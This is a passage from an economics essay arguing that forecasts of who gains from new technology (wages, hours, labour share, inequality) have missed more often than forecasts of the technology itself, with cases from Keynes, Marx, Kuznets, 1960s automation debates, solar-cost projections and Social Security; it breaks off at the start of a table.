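# Why forecasts of who benefits from a technology miss more often than forecasts of the technology

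## The steps between a new technology and people's incomes

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might work fifteen hours a week. He was about right on living standards. British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to Crafts's *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), and Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts American output per person in 2022 at 7.3 times its 1930 level. But he was wrong on the working week, since British men's annual hours had fallen by only about a quarter by 2011.

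Keynes had made two sorts of prediction. A technical forecast is a prediction about what a technology will be able to do, when, or at what cost. A distributional forecast is a prediction about who gains from a technology and who loses, for example in wages, hours, jobs or income shares. Keynes based his figure for living standards on the growth of technical efficiency and the accumulation of capital, so it is close to a technical forecast. His figure for the working week is distributional, because it concerns how people would take the gains. Crafts quotes Pecchi and Piga, the editors of a 2008 collection on the essay, who asked how Keynes could have been so right about growth and so wrong about labour and leisure. Only a count of old forecasts can show whether his case is typical, but a distributional forecaster does have more to get right than a technical one.

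### From capability to the division of the gains

Five steps lie between a new machine and somebody's income: capability, cost, adoption, productivity, and the division of the gains. Consider a machine that sorts parcels in a warehouse. Capability is whether the machine can do the job with an acceptable number of mistakes. Cost is whether it does the job more cheaply than people do, which depends on their wages as well as the price of the machine. Adoption is how many warehouses buy it and how soon; some owners will have to rebuild the floor first, or will wait until the old equipment wears out. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, measured here in parcels handled. Technology is only one influence on it. *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (Brill, Holman, Morris and colleagues, 2017), an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, also lists capital investment,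 the use of existing capacity, purchased inputs, management and the skills of the workforce.

To see how the gains are divided, suppose the warehouse handled 100 parcels per hour of work and charged 40 pence a parcel. It took in £40 per hour worked, paid the worker £24 and left £16 for the owners. The machine raises output to 150 parcels per hour of work.

- If the price and the wage both stay where they were, takings rise to £60 and the owners keep £36, out of which they must pay for the machine.
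- If the workers can secure the same 60 per cent of takings as before, their pay rises by half, to £36.
- If rival warehouses install the machine too and competition pushes the price down by a third, takings return to £40, worker and owner get what they got before, and the customers have the whole gain.

The machine, its cost, its adoption and its effect on productivity are the same in all three cases. Unless the warehouse finds more parcels to sort, it also now needs a third fewer hours of work, and may lay people off or shorten everybody's week. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that workers who become more productive can work less for the same real wage, work as long as before for more money, or settle somewhere in between.

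The outcome depends on several things that an engineer's report on the machine does not cover, including competition among warehouses, institutions, and workers' bargaining power. Institutions are the rules and organisations that shape pay and hours, such as unions, minimum wages, hours laws, taxes, ownership and customs. Bargaining power is the share of the gains from employment that workers can secure in their pay. It depends partly on institutions and partly on each worker's outside option, which is what they would receive if their present job ended.

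The last step can turn out very differently from one American industry to another. Brill and colleagues examined 183 industries from 1987 to 2015. Among software publishers, output per hour rose 11.6 per cent a year while the workers' share of the industry's income fell from 53 to 30 per cent. Among makers of computers and related equipment, output per hour rose 16.0 per cent a year, yet hourly pay fell 3.4 per cent a year when measured in the consumer goods it could buy. Measured in computers, it rose 14.0 per cent a year, because computers were getting cheaper so fast. Most of the gain therefore went to people who bought computers, and a forecaster who considered only wages and profits would have overlooked them.

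Forecasts of who benefits could miss more often than technical forecasts because they depend on more steps, even if each step were equally hard to predict. If a forecaster had an 80 per cent chance of judging each of the five steps correctly, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting all five right would be about 33 per cent. A technical forecast that covered only capability and cost would have a 64 per cent chance of being right. These figures are only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent and sometimes cancel out.

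### The arithmetic of average pay

A real wage is pay adjusted for changes in prices, so that it tracks what the pay will buy. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Simple arithmetic connects both to labour productivity:

real pay per hour = (total real pay ÷ total output) × (total output ÷ hours worked)

The right-hand side is the labour share multiplied by labour productivity. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add, so:

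growth in average real pay ≈ growth in labour productivity + growth in the labour share

This identity holds in any economy, whatever caused the changes, as long as the same price index converts both pay and output into real terms.

Suppose productivity rises 2 per cent a year for 25 years, ending 64 per cent higher. If the labour share of income stays constant, average real pay also rises 64 per cent. If the labour share instead falls from 64 to 58 per cent over those years, pay rises by a factor of 1.64 × 58/64, or 1.49. That is a gain of 49 per cent, or about 1.6 per cent a year. A forecaster who predicted productivity exactly but assumed a constant labour share would have overstated the rise in pay by 15 percentage points, nearly a third of the actual gain.

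This assumption was once respectable. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, Giandrea and Sprague quote Keynes, who in 1939 counted the stability of the labour share among the best-established facts in economic statistics. For the American economy outside farming and government, the paper puts the share at 63.6 per cent in early 1972 and 58.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2016. That is close to the fall in the example, but it took 44 years. By the third quarter of 2026 the share had fallen further, to 53.0 per cent, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

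*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a different figure for the same quarter, 49.6 per cent, which is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That figure excludes the self-employed, whereas the Bureau's includes an estimate of what their labour earns. Anyone scoring a forecast of "labour's share" therefore has to specify the measure first.

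Economists still disagree, decades later, about why the labour share fell, so forecasters could hardly have been sure of the cause beforehand. Karabarbounis and Neiman, whose work Giandrea and Sprague summarise, studied more than 50 countries and traced about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and relatively less labour. Lawrence argued instead that capital and labour are complements. This dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when relative prices change. Cheaper machines lower the labour share if they replace workers easily, but tend to raise it if machines and workers are complements. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attribute about a third of the American decline to how statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed. Other explanations include the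 shift of sales towards "superstar" firms with low labour shares, which *Labour share developments over the past two decades* documents, and the weakening of unions, which GDN Online mentions alongside globalisation and automation.

### Why the typical worker's pay can differ again

The identity concerns average pay and uses a single price index, but workers do not buy the same mix of goods that they produce. If consumer prices rise faster than the prices of the economy's output, pay buys less than the identity implies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* separates the two effects for the American economy outside farming and government. The figures are in percentage points a year, and a minus sign means that hourly pay, measured in consumer goods, grew more slowly than productivity.

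| Period | Total gap | Part due to the labour share | Part due to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| 1973–1990 | −0.63 | −0.09 | −0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | −0.68 | +0.08 | −0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | −1.13 | −0.63 | −0.49 |

Between 1973 and 2000, prices accounted for nearly all of the gap between pay and productivity. After 2000, the labour share accounted for the larger part. A forecaster who relied on the earlier pattern would have misidentified the main source of the gap after 2000.

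Average pay can also rise while most people see little of it. When pay at the top grows fastest, the average rises faster than the median, the wage that half of workers earn more than and half earn less than. *Decoupling of Wages from Productivity* (Schwellnus, Kappeler and Pionnier, 2017) measured this in 24 countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, from about 1995 to 2013. The labour share fell significantly in about two thirds of the countries, but the ratio of median to average wages fell in all but two. The cause appears to be pay growth at the very top, because wages at the threshold of the best-paid tenth grew about as fast as the median, while the average wage of the top 1 per cent grew several times as fast.

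Forecasters of inequality often use a wage premium, the extra pay that one group of workers earns over another. The best known is the college wage premium, the extra pay that graduates earn over workers with only a high school education. Even if forecasters had predicted that premium correctly, they would have learned little about whether the incomes of the top 1 per cent would pull away from everyone else's.

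The causes of the gap between productivity and pay growth differ by country and period. According to *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013* (2017), median real wages grew more slowly than productivity in eight of eleven OECD countries, with no common cause. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, has broken down the gap between productivity and median pay over seven overlapping periods. Rising pay inequality widened the gap in every period, by between 0.29 and 1.09 percentage points a year, while changes in the labour share widened it in some periods and narrowed it in others.

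In the earlier example, productivity rises 64 per cent and average pay 49 per cent over 25 years. If the median also slips by a tenth relative to the average, median pay rises 34 per cent. If consumer prices then outpace output prices by half a point a year, about the American rate after 2000, the typical worker can buy only 18 per cent more than at the start. Forecasts that productivity will rise by two thirds and that most workers will hardly notice could both be correct over the same period.

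### What counts as a miss

The claim that forecasts of who benefits "miss more often" may mean that they have a lower hit rate (the share of forecasts that come true under a stated rule) or that they are further from the outcome. Evidence can support one of these claims and contradict the other.

A forecaster in 1972 who expected the American labour share to stay at 63.6 per cent would have been off by about 10.6 points in 2026. That is a sixth of the original figure, which is not much after 54 years, but the forecast would have missed the decline and with it a large part of what happened to pay. A forecaster in 1987 who expected output per hour in computer manufacturing to rise 10 per cent a year would have predicted a fourteenfold rise by 2015, when the actual rise was more than sixtyfold. Most judges would credit this forecaster with having foreseen the computer revolution, although the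 number was wrong by a factor of four. The computer forecast was much better on direction, even though its error was larger.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them occur. Someone can be well calibrated on a difficult subject and still have a low hit rate, if their stated confidence is also low.

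A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some other stated event happens first, and it is hard to score when the condition fails. Keynes claimed that the economic problem might be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later. A strict judge would have to call that claim untested, while a looser one would mark it wrong.

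There are three competing explanations for why forecasts of who benefits miss more often than forecasts of the technology. The first is that institutions and bargaining power decide who gains, and these change for political reasons that no study of the technology can reveal. The second is that markets decide, through prices, new products and the choices of millions of firms and workers, and these responses are too hard to predict. The third is that the gap comes largely from how people choose and score forecasts, for instance when they remember the boldest correct forecasts of technology and the most embarrassing wrong forecasts of who would gain. Because this kind of selection could create the appearance of a gap where none exists, the scored collections of forecasts have to be examined first.

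## How often long-range forecasts of technology and of the economy came true

Three researchers have checked long-range forecasts against what happened. Together, their work covers forecasts published from 1890 to 2000. Only one, George Wise, directly compared predictions about technologies with predictions about their effects.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions that Americans made in those years. Fewer than half had come true, or were on the way to coming true, when he wrote. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and the difference was too large to put down easily to chance. But effects cover more than who benefits, and would include, for example, a prediction that the aeroplane would make war impossible.

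Wise also found that people with general technical expertise did at best slightly better than others, and that specialists did no better in their own field. So predictions of effects probably did not go wrong merely because engineers were writing outside their subject. A lack of caution does not explain the gap well either, since people who expected things to stay the same were right about as often as people who expected change.

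### The hundred innovations in *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, had a panel judge how many of them had arrived.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds graded each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

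1. a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might still happen
4. a wrong prediction
5. a prediction so odd that the judge wondered what the forecasters were thinking

Albright averaged the eight grades and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, since a forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from the eighth would average 2.125 and fail.

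About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The best rated included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The worst rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had occurred, and they disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as one about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

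Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. They rated a separate list of 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must therefore have put each of the main hundred above 83 per cent. If so, their calibration was very poor, although they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

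Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications were correct. In every other field the figure was about 50 per cent or lower. His explanation is that anyone could see in 1967 that the technologies behind computing and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable. Cheaper components also made experiments cheaper, so more people could contribute improvements, which kept the trend going.

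A fast, steady trend also makes a forecaster's other mistakes matter less. Suppose the price of a technology falls by 40 per cent a year, and a forecaster thinks a product will sell once the price is a tenth of today's. That will take about four and a half years. If the price has to fall to a hundredth, the product arrives only four and a half years later than predicted. If the price falls by only 5 per cent a year, the same mistake makes the prediction about 45 years too early. A forecaster of computing in 1967 could therefore be very wrong about what an application required and still be right that it would exist by 2000.

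These forecasts were about what technologies would do and how widely people would use them. Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would use computers everywhere, but that forecast did not cover how the pay of the clerks who used them would change.

### 435 forecasts checked against one rule

Muehlhauser wanted to know how far his employer, a grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, could rely on long-range forecasts. He commissioned a study from Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts, each looking ten or more years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including reports by NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. The team judged 761 of the forecasts specific enough to check and established what had happened for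 435.

A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made 30 years ahead had nine years' leeway each way. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside that range. Forecasts also failed if the event came too early. Mullins marked a 1967 forecast about the labour force in 2000 wrong because it had already come true by 1969.

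| Subject | Forecasts checked | Came true | Hit rate, as Mullins gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 18% |

Technology forecasts came true about twice as often as economic ones. If the two kinds were equally likely to succeed and every forecast were independent, a gap this wide would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples. But the forecasts were not really independent, because the 91 economic ones came from only eight documents, and a forecaster who assumed too much growth could have missed on many countries at once. The successes in this table add up to 147, but those in Mullins's tables of methods and documents add up to 152. Even if all five missing successes were economic, the economic hit rate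 would be only 24 per cent.

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Two small categories, with 15 forecasts between them, are left out here.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Came true | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numerical data | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 40 | 30% |
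| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

The low score for expert opinion fits Wise's finding that expertise barely helped, but it rests on very little evidence, since 60 of the 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The accuracy of trend forecasts also varied widely between documents. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right in 19 of 28 cases in a NASA report on space technology, but in only 2 of 10 in a United Nations report on agriculture.

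The choice of method explains little of why economic forecasts did badly, although Mullins suggests that forecasters' reliance on weaker methods may be the reason. About 53 per cent of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, 37 per cent from models and 10 per cent from numerical trends. If they had succeeded as often as the average forecast made by the same method, about 35 per cent would have come true, but only 18 per cent did. The length of the horizon also appears to matter little in this collection. The hit rate was 34 per cent for forecasts made ten years ahead, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent for longer ones.

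To judge these hit rates, Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years, so a guess has a 7 in 59 chance, or 12 per cent. A 30-year forecast has a window of 19 years, so the chance is 32 per cent. Averaging over all horizons from 1 to 36 years, Mullins got 21 per cent and concluded that every method did better than guessing.

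That conclusion is too strong. Mullins's test could show that a method was worse than guessing, but not that it was better. Expert opinion passed with a hit rate below 21 per cent. The average for guessing also includes horizons of one to nine years, although the collection contains no forecasts that short. Without them, it rises to about 25 per cent, well above the hit rate for economic forecasts. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, does not find the random-guess comparison convincing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* (2019), he points out that forecasters can get a high score by choosing easy questions. World population, for example, changes slowly enough that a forecaster can come close by extending the recent trend. A later section considers whether differences in difficulty and scoring produce the gap between technology and economic forecasts.

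### What the economic forecasts were about

Many of the economic forecasts behind the 18 per cent hit rate were about the size of the economy, so the rate does not measure how well people forecast who gains. Mullins lists 17 forecasts that used gross national product, a measure of a country's total output and income, and another that world output would grow by 3.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 2000. A few forecasts in the wider collection came closer to predicting who gains. One, made in 1987, was that 52 per cent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. Others concerned the "lower middle class", without saying what income would put someone in it. Mullins did not give a separate hit rate for wages, hours or income shares.

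Mullins's results show that forecasters often got output wrong, whereas the claim under test is that they know roughly what a technology will do for output but misjudge who will get the gains. A forecaster who is wrong about output per hour will usually be wrong about average pay as well.

Technology forecasts do not have a good record either. In Mullins's collection 63 per cent of them failed, as did about 55 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of innovations. In Wise's collection fewer than half of all predictions came true, and predictions of effects did worse than predictions of technology. The three collections therefore support a difference between two rather low hit rates, and only Wise's bears directly on the consequences of a technology.

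### Forecasting costs from their own history

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of old forecasts by testing a simple rule on past data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, did this with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and household appliances. For each technology, they forecast costs after a past date using only the data available by that date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This is an out-of-sample test, because they did not use the later data to build the rule.

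The rule is a generalised version of Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip company Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond assume that costs follow a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

An average yearly change in logarithms corresponds to a constant percentage change. In most tests, Farmer and Lafond estimated this average from the five most recent yearly changes, then extended it for up to 20 years. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way.

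There are two sources of error. Random shocks add up over time, because a shock this year shifts the starting point for every later year. The forecaster may also have estimated the average yearly change wrongly, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. If *h* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past changes used, the expected squared error grows in proportion to:

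*h* + *h*² ÷ *m*

With five past changes, this comes to 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of this figure, so it is about nine times larger at 20 years than at one year. With 16 past changes, the 20-year figure falls from 100 to 45.

The actual errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies. They were larger than the simplest version of the model predicted because shocks tended to persist from one year to the next, but Farmer and Lafond could match them by adding that persistence to the model. A forecaster using the method therefore knows roughly how large an error to expect. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

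This record is better than the hit rates for technical forecasting in general suggest, but it covers a favourable set of cases. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole period, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies to drop. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Costs have fallen at a remarkably steady rate only among the minority that have become cheaper.

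The method also forecasts only a technology's cost, not the later steps that determine people's incomes. It would still have been a useful check on expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, while the actual cost was generally rising.

### The official forecasts of solar power

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power for nearly two decades. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them with the large models of energy and the economy that inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 80 per cent,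 compared with about 23 per cent at the average projected rate.

The modellers had data showing that solar was improving quickly, but they limited how far it could improve in their models. These models calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources, and if solar became cheap enough they would project it being built faster than seemed physically or socially possible. To prevent this, the modellers capped the speed of construction and set minimum costs for solar. Real costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

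The modellers call these figures projections, not forecasts, and Way and colleagues agree that treating them as forecasts would have been a mistake. But a far more accurate forecast was available at the time. Other researchers published it in 2010, basing it on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also underestimated how much solar capacity the world would install. According to pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), the researcher Auke Hoekstra compared each year's IEA projection with the outcome and found that every projection since 2002 had been too low. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency assumed that yearly installations would stay at about their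 current level. When they rose, it raised the starting point and again assumed that they would stay level.

Private forecasters made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts (billion watts) of generating capacity through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during a pandemic. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reported that the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 per cent in six months.

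In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, its 2022 path to net-zero emissions, yearly solar installations peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world had already reached 593 gigawatts a year in 2024, according to a column by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer in pv magazine. In October 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts for that year, but it cut its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by 5 per cent because of policy changes in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its *World Energy Outlook* for 2025 again projects installations close to the current level, averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035 depending on the scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

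Some of these misses were about cost and others about adoption, the second and third steps between a technology and people's incomes. Adoption depends on subsidies, permits and electricity prices as well as on the panels, so the forecasters also had to predict government policy. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer studied all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that its projections of total energy demand, a broad economic quantity, were largely accurate. Its forecasts for one particular technology were badly wrong, so a technical forecast is not always easier to make than an economic one.

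## What was forecast about wages, jobs and income shares, and what happened

The scored collections contain few forecasts about who gains, so this section relies on six well-known cases from the 1840s to the 2010s. These cases cannot give a hit rate, because forecasts often become famous for failing or for being useful in an argument, and nobody has counted the unremarkable forecasts of pay that came true. But the cases can show which step went wrong, and by how much. Separate sections cover forecasts of working hours and of the college wage premium.

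### Marx and Engels on pay under machinery

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described a country where output was growing rapidly while workers stayed poor. Three years later, in the *Communist Manifesto*, he and Karl Marx wrote that workers become poorer as industry advances. Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that machines let employers produce more with fewer workers, and that those who lose their jobs compete for the remaining ones, which holds wages down however much output grows.

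It is unclear what would count as a miss for Marx's forecast about workers. The *Manifesto* reads like a prediction of falling living standards. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that the worker's situation would get worse whether pay was high or low, a claim that wage data cannot refute. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) takes Marx to have expected constant real wages.

Marx and Engels were right that machines would go on raising output. Allen compared the growth of British output per worker with the growth of real wages, in per cent a year:

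| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

On these figures, Engels described the recent past fairly. Output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. But the pattern changed around the time his book came out. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 per cent and real wages 123 per cent. A forecast made in 1840 that real wages would stay constant would have been too low by a factor of more than two by 1900, and a forecast that they would fall would have been further off. Allen estimates that labour's share of income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900.

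Allen argues that new technology raised the demand for capital, and profits rose with it. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose in line with output. In his account, the profits that Engels deplored paid for the investment that ended the wage stagnation. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

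Historians also dispute how large the early gap between output per worker and wages was. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated the rise in output per worker from 1780 to 1840 as 39 per cent instead of 46. With Allen's own cost-of-living index, the rise in real wages is 18 per cent instead of 12. Using newer output data, Crafts found that by 1820 output per worker was 15.9 per cent above its 1770 level and real earnings were 11.6 per cent above theirs, a small gap. It then widened, but was small again by 1850.

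Prices explain much of the difference between the two accounts. Cotton cloth and other exports from British factories became cheaper faster than the goods workers bought. Pay kept up with output after 1800 when measured in the prices of what the economy produced, and Crafts estimates that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent over the same years.

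Rival wage series widen the range further. Two recent ones put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 per cent. Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. These disputes affect how accurate Engels's description of his own time appears, but they make little difference to how we judge the forecast, which failed in the decades that followed.

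### Kuznets on inequality in rich countries

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets published *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*. In his data for the United States, Britain and Germany, incomes had become more equal since about the 1920s. The share of family income received by the richest 5 per cent of American families fell from 31 per cent in 1929 to about 20 per cent in the years after the Second World War.

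Part of his explanation was the movement of people from farms to cities. Suppose everyone in the countryside earns 1 and everyone in the city earns 2, and a proportion *p* of the population lives in the city. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when all incomes are equal towards 1 when one person has everything, is then:

*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *p*)

If city workers earn twice as much as country workers, the Gini coefficient is 0.08 when a tenth of people work in the city, 0.17 (close to its peak) when four tenths do, and 0.05 when nine tenths do. Inequality rises and then falls even though wages in each place stay the same, because nearly everyone is in the country at the start and in the city at the end. Kuznets also thought that taxes, inheritance laws and the political weight of new city-dwellers would help to narrow income gaps.

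Kuznets called the paper perhaps 5 per cent information and 95 per cent speculation. But other economists turned his account into a general rule, the "Kuznets curve", and expected inequality to go on falling or stay low as countries grew rich, so they are as responsible for the forecast as he is.

Growth and the movement off the land continued, and for about 25 years the distributional forecast looked right too, but then American inequality began to rise. Johnson (2020), in *How Does Earnings Inequality Affect Social Security Financing?*, used administrative records to show that between 1990 and 2017 average earnings, after inflation, rose 20 per cent for the bottom 90 per cent of workers, 46 per cent for the top 10 per cent, and 58 per cent for the top 1 per cent. The ratio of average earnings in the top tenth to average earnings in the rest therefore rose 22 per cent. Kuznets gave no numbers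 for the future, so only the direction of his forecast can be judged, and it was right until about 1980 and wrong afterwards.

One reason is that the arithmetic of farm and city assumes everyone in the city earns the same. Once nearly everyone has left the land, further migration cannot change inequality much, and the inequality that remains comes from differences in income within the modern economy, which the arithmetic leaves out. Johnson lists three possible causes of the widening of inequality: technology that favoured well-educated workers, the growth of international trade, and the decline of unions. The figures cannot show which mattered most.

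### The American automation debate of the 1960s

In the 1950s and 1960s some observers expected computers and automatic factory equipment to destroy a huge number of jobs. Congress held hearings, and the government began several studies. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. Jobs could then no longer provide most people's income, they wrote, so the government should guarantee everyone an income.

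The predicted machines of almost unlimited capacity never came. Growth in output per hour slowed from 2.8 per cent a year in the 25 years before 1974 to about 1.5 per cent a year from then until the mid-1990s, according to the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023). Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate and in 47 years at the later one. Mass unemployment did not arrive either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the issue faded once growth picked up in the late 1960s and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. Because the machines never came, the episode does not show whether the signatories were right about how they would affect incomes.

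In February 1966, a national commission that Congress had asked to study the question published *Technology and the American Economy*. It found no sharp break in the pace of technical progress and expected none in the next ten years. The commissioners thought technology removed particular jobs, while total spending in the economy determined the level of unemployment. They still recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a floor under family incomes. By the usual standards, the forecast was good. Productivity stayed near its old trend until 1974. Unemployment stayed below 4 per cent for the rest of the decade, helped by tax cuts and war spending, which roughly fit the commission's view that weak demand had kept it high.

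Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, made both kinds of forecast. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person could do. In 1985 they were still far from being able to.

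Simon's economic forecasts held up better. He argued that an economy can keep its people employed at any level of technology, because they move into the work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. He expected most of the gains from technology to reach workers as higher real wages, since the return on capital tends to stay fairly steady over the long run. In 1966 he wrote that the world's economic problems in that generation and the next would be problems of scarcity, not of too much abundance.

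About 66 million Americans had jobs in 1960 and 107 million in 1985. Real pay also rose, but between 1973 and 1990 it grew about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity, and the typical worker did worse than the average. So Simon was right about jobs, roughly right about the direction of pay, and too optimistic about how much it would rise. On a strict reading, however, his employment forecast was conditional. It was meant to hold even when machines could do anything, which they could not in the years he had in mind.

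### The 1983 reform of Social Security

Social Security, the American public pension, depends on a payroll tax. Workers and employers each pay 6.2 per cent of earnings up to a yearly cap ($132,900 in 2019). Congress reformed the system in 1983, when it was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time. The programme's actuaries then projected that the trust funds would last through 2060. According to Brookings' *Social Security*, they are now expected to run out in 2034, 26 years earlier.

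One cause is uneven pay growth. The cap rises each year with average wages, so the share of earnings under it stays the same if everybody's pay grows at the same rate and falls if pay at the top grows faster. For example, if nine workers earn $50,000 each, one earns $150,000 and the cap is $100,000, the tax covers 92 per cent of their earnings. If the nine then get a 20 per cent rise and the tenth gets 46 per cent, the rates that Johnson found for the bottom 90 and top 10 per cent of workers, average pay rises 26.5 per cent and the cap rises with it to $126,500, but the tax covers only 88 per cent of earnings.

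In the real system, the share under the cap fell from 90 per cent in 1983 to 82.7 per cent in 2017. Johnson estimated what would have happened if it had stayed at 90 per cent, using the actuaries' own projections of 2018 as the baseline. By several measures the effect is substantial, but it is well short of the whole shortfall:

| Measure | Actuaries' projection | With 90% of earnings taxed since 1983 | Part of the gap removed |
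|---|---|---|---|
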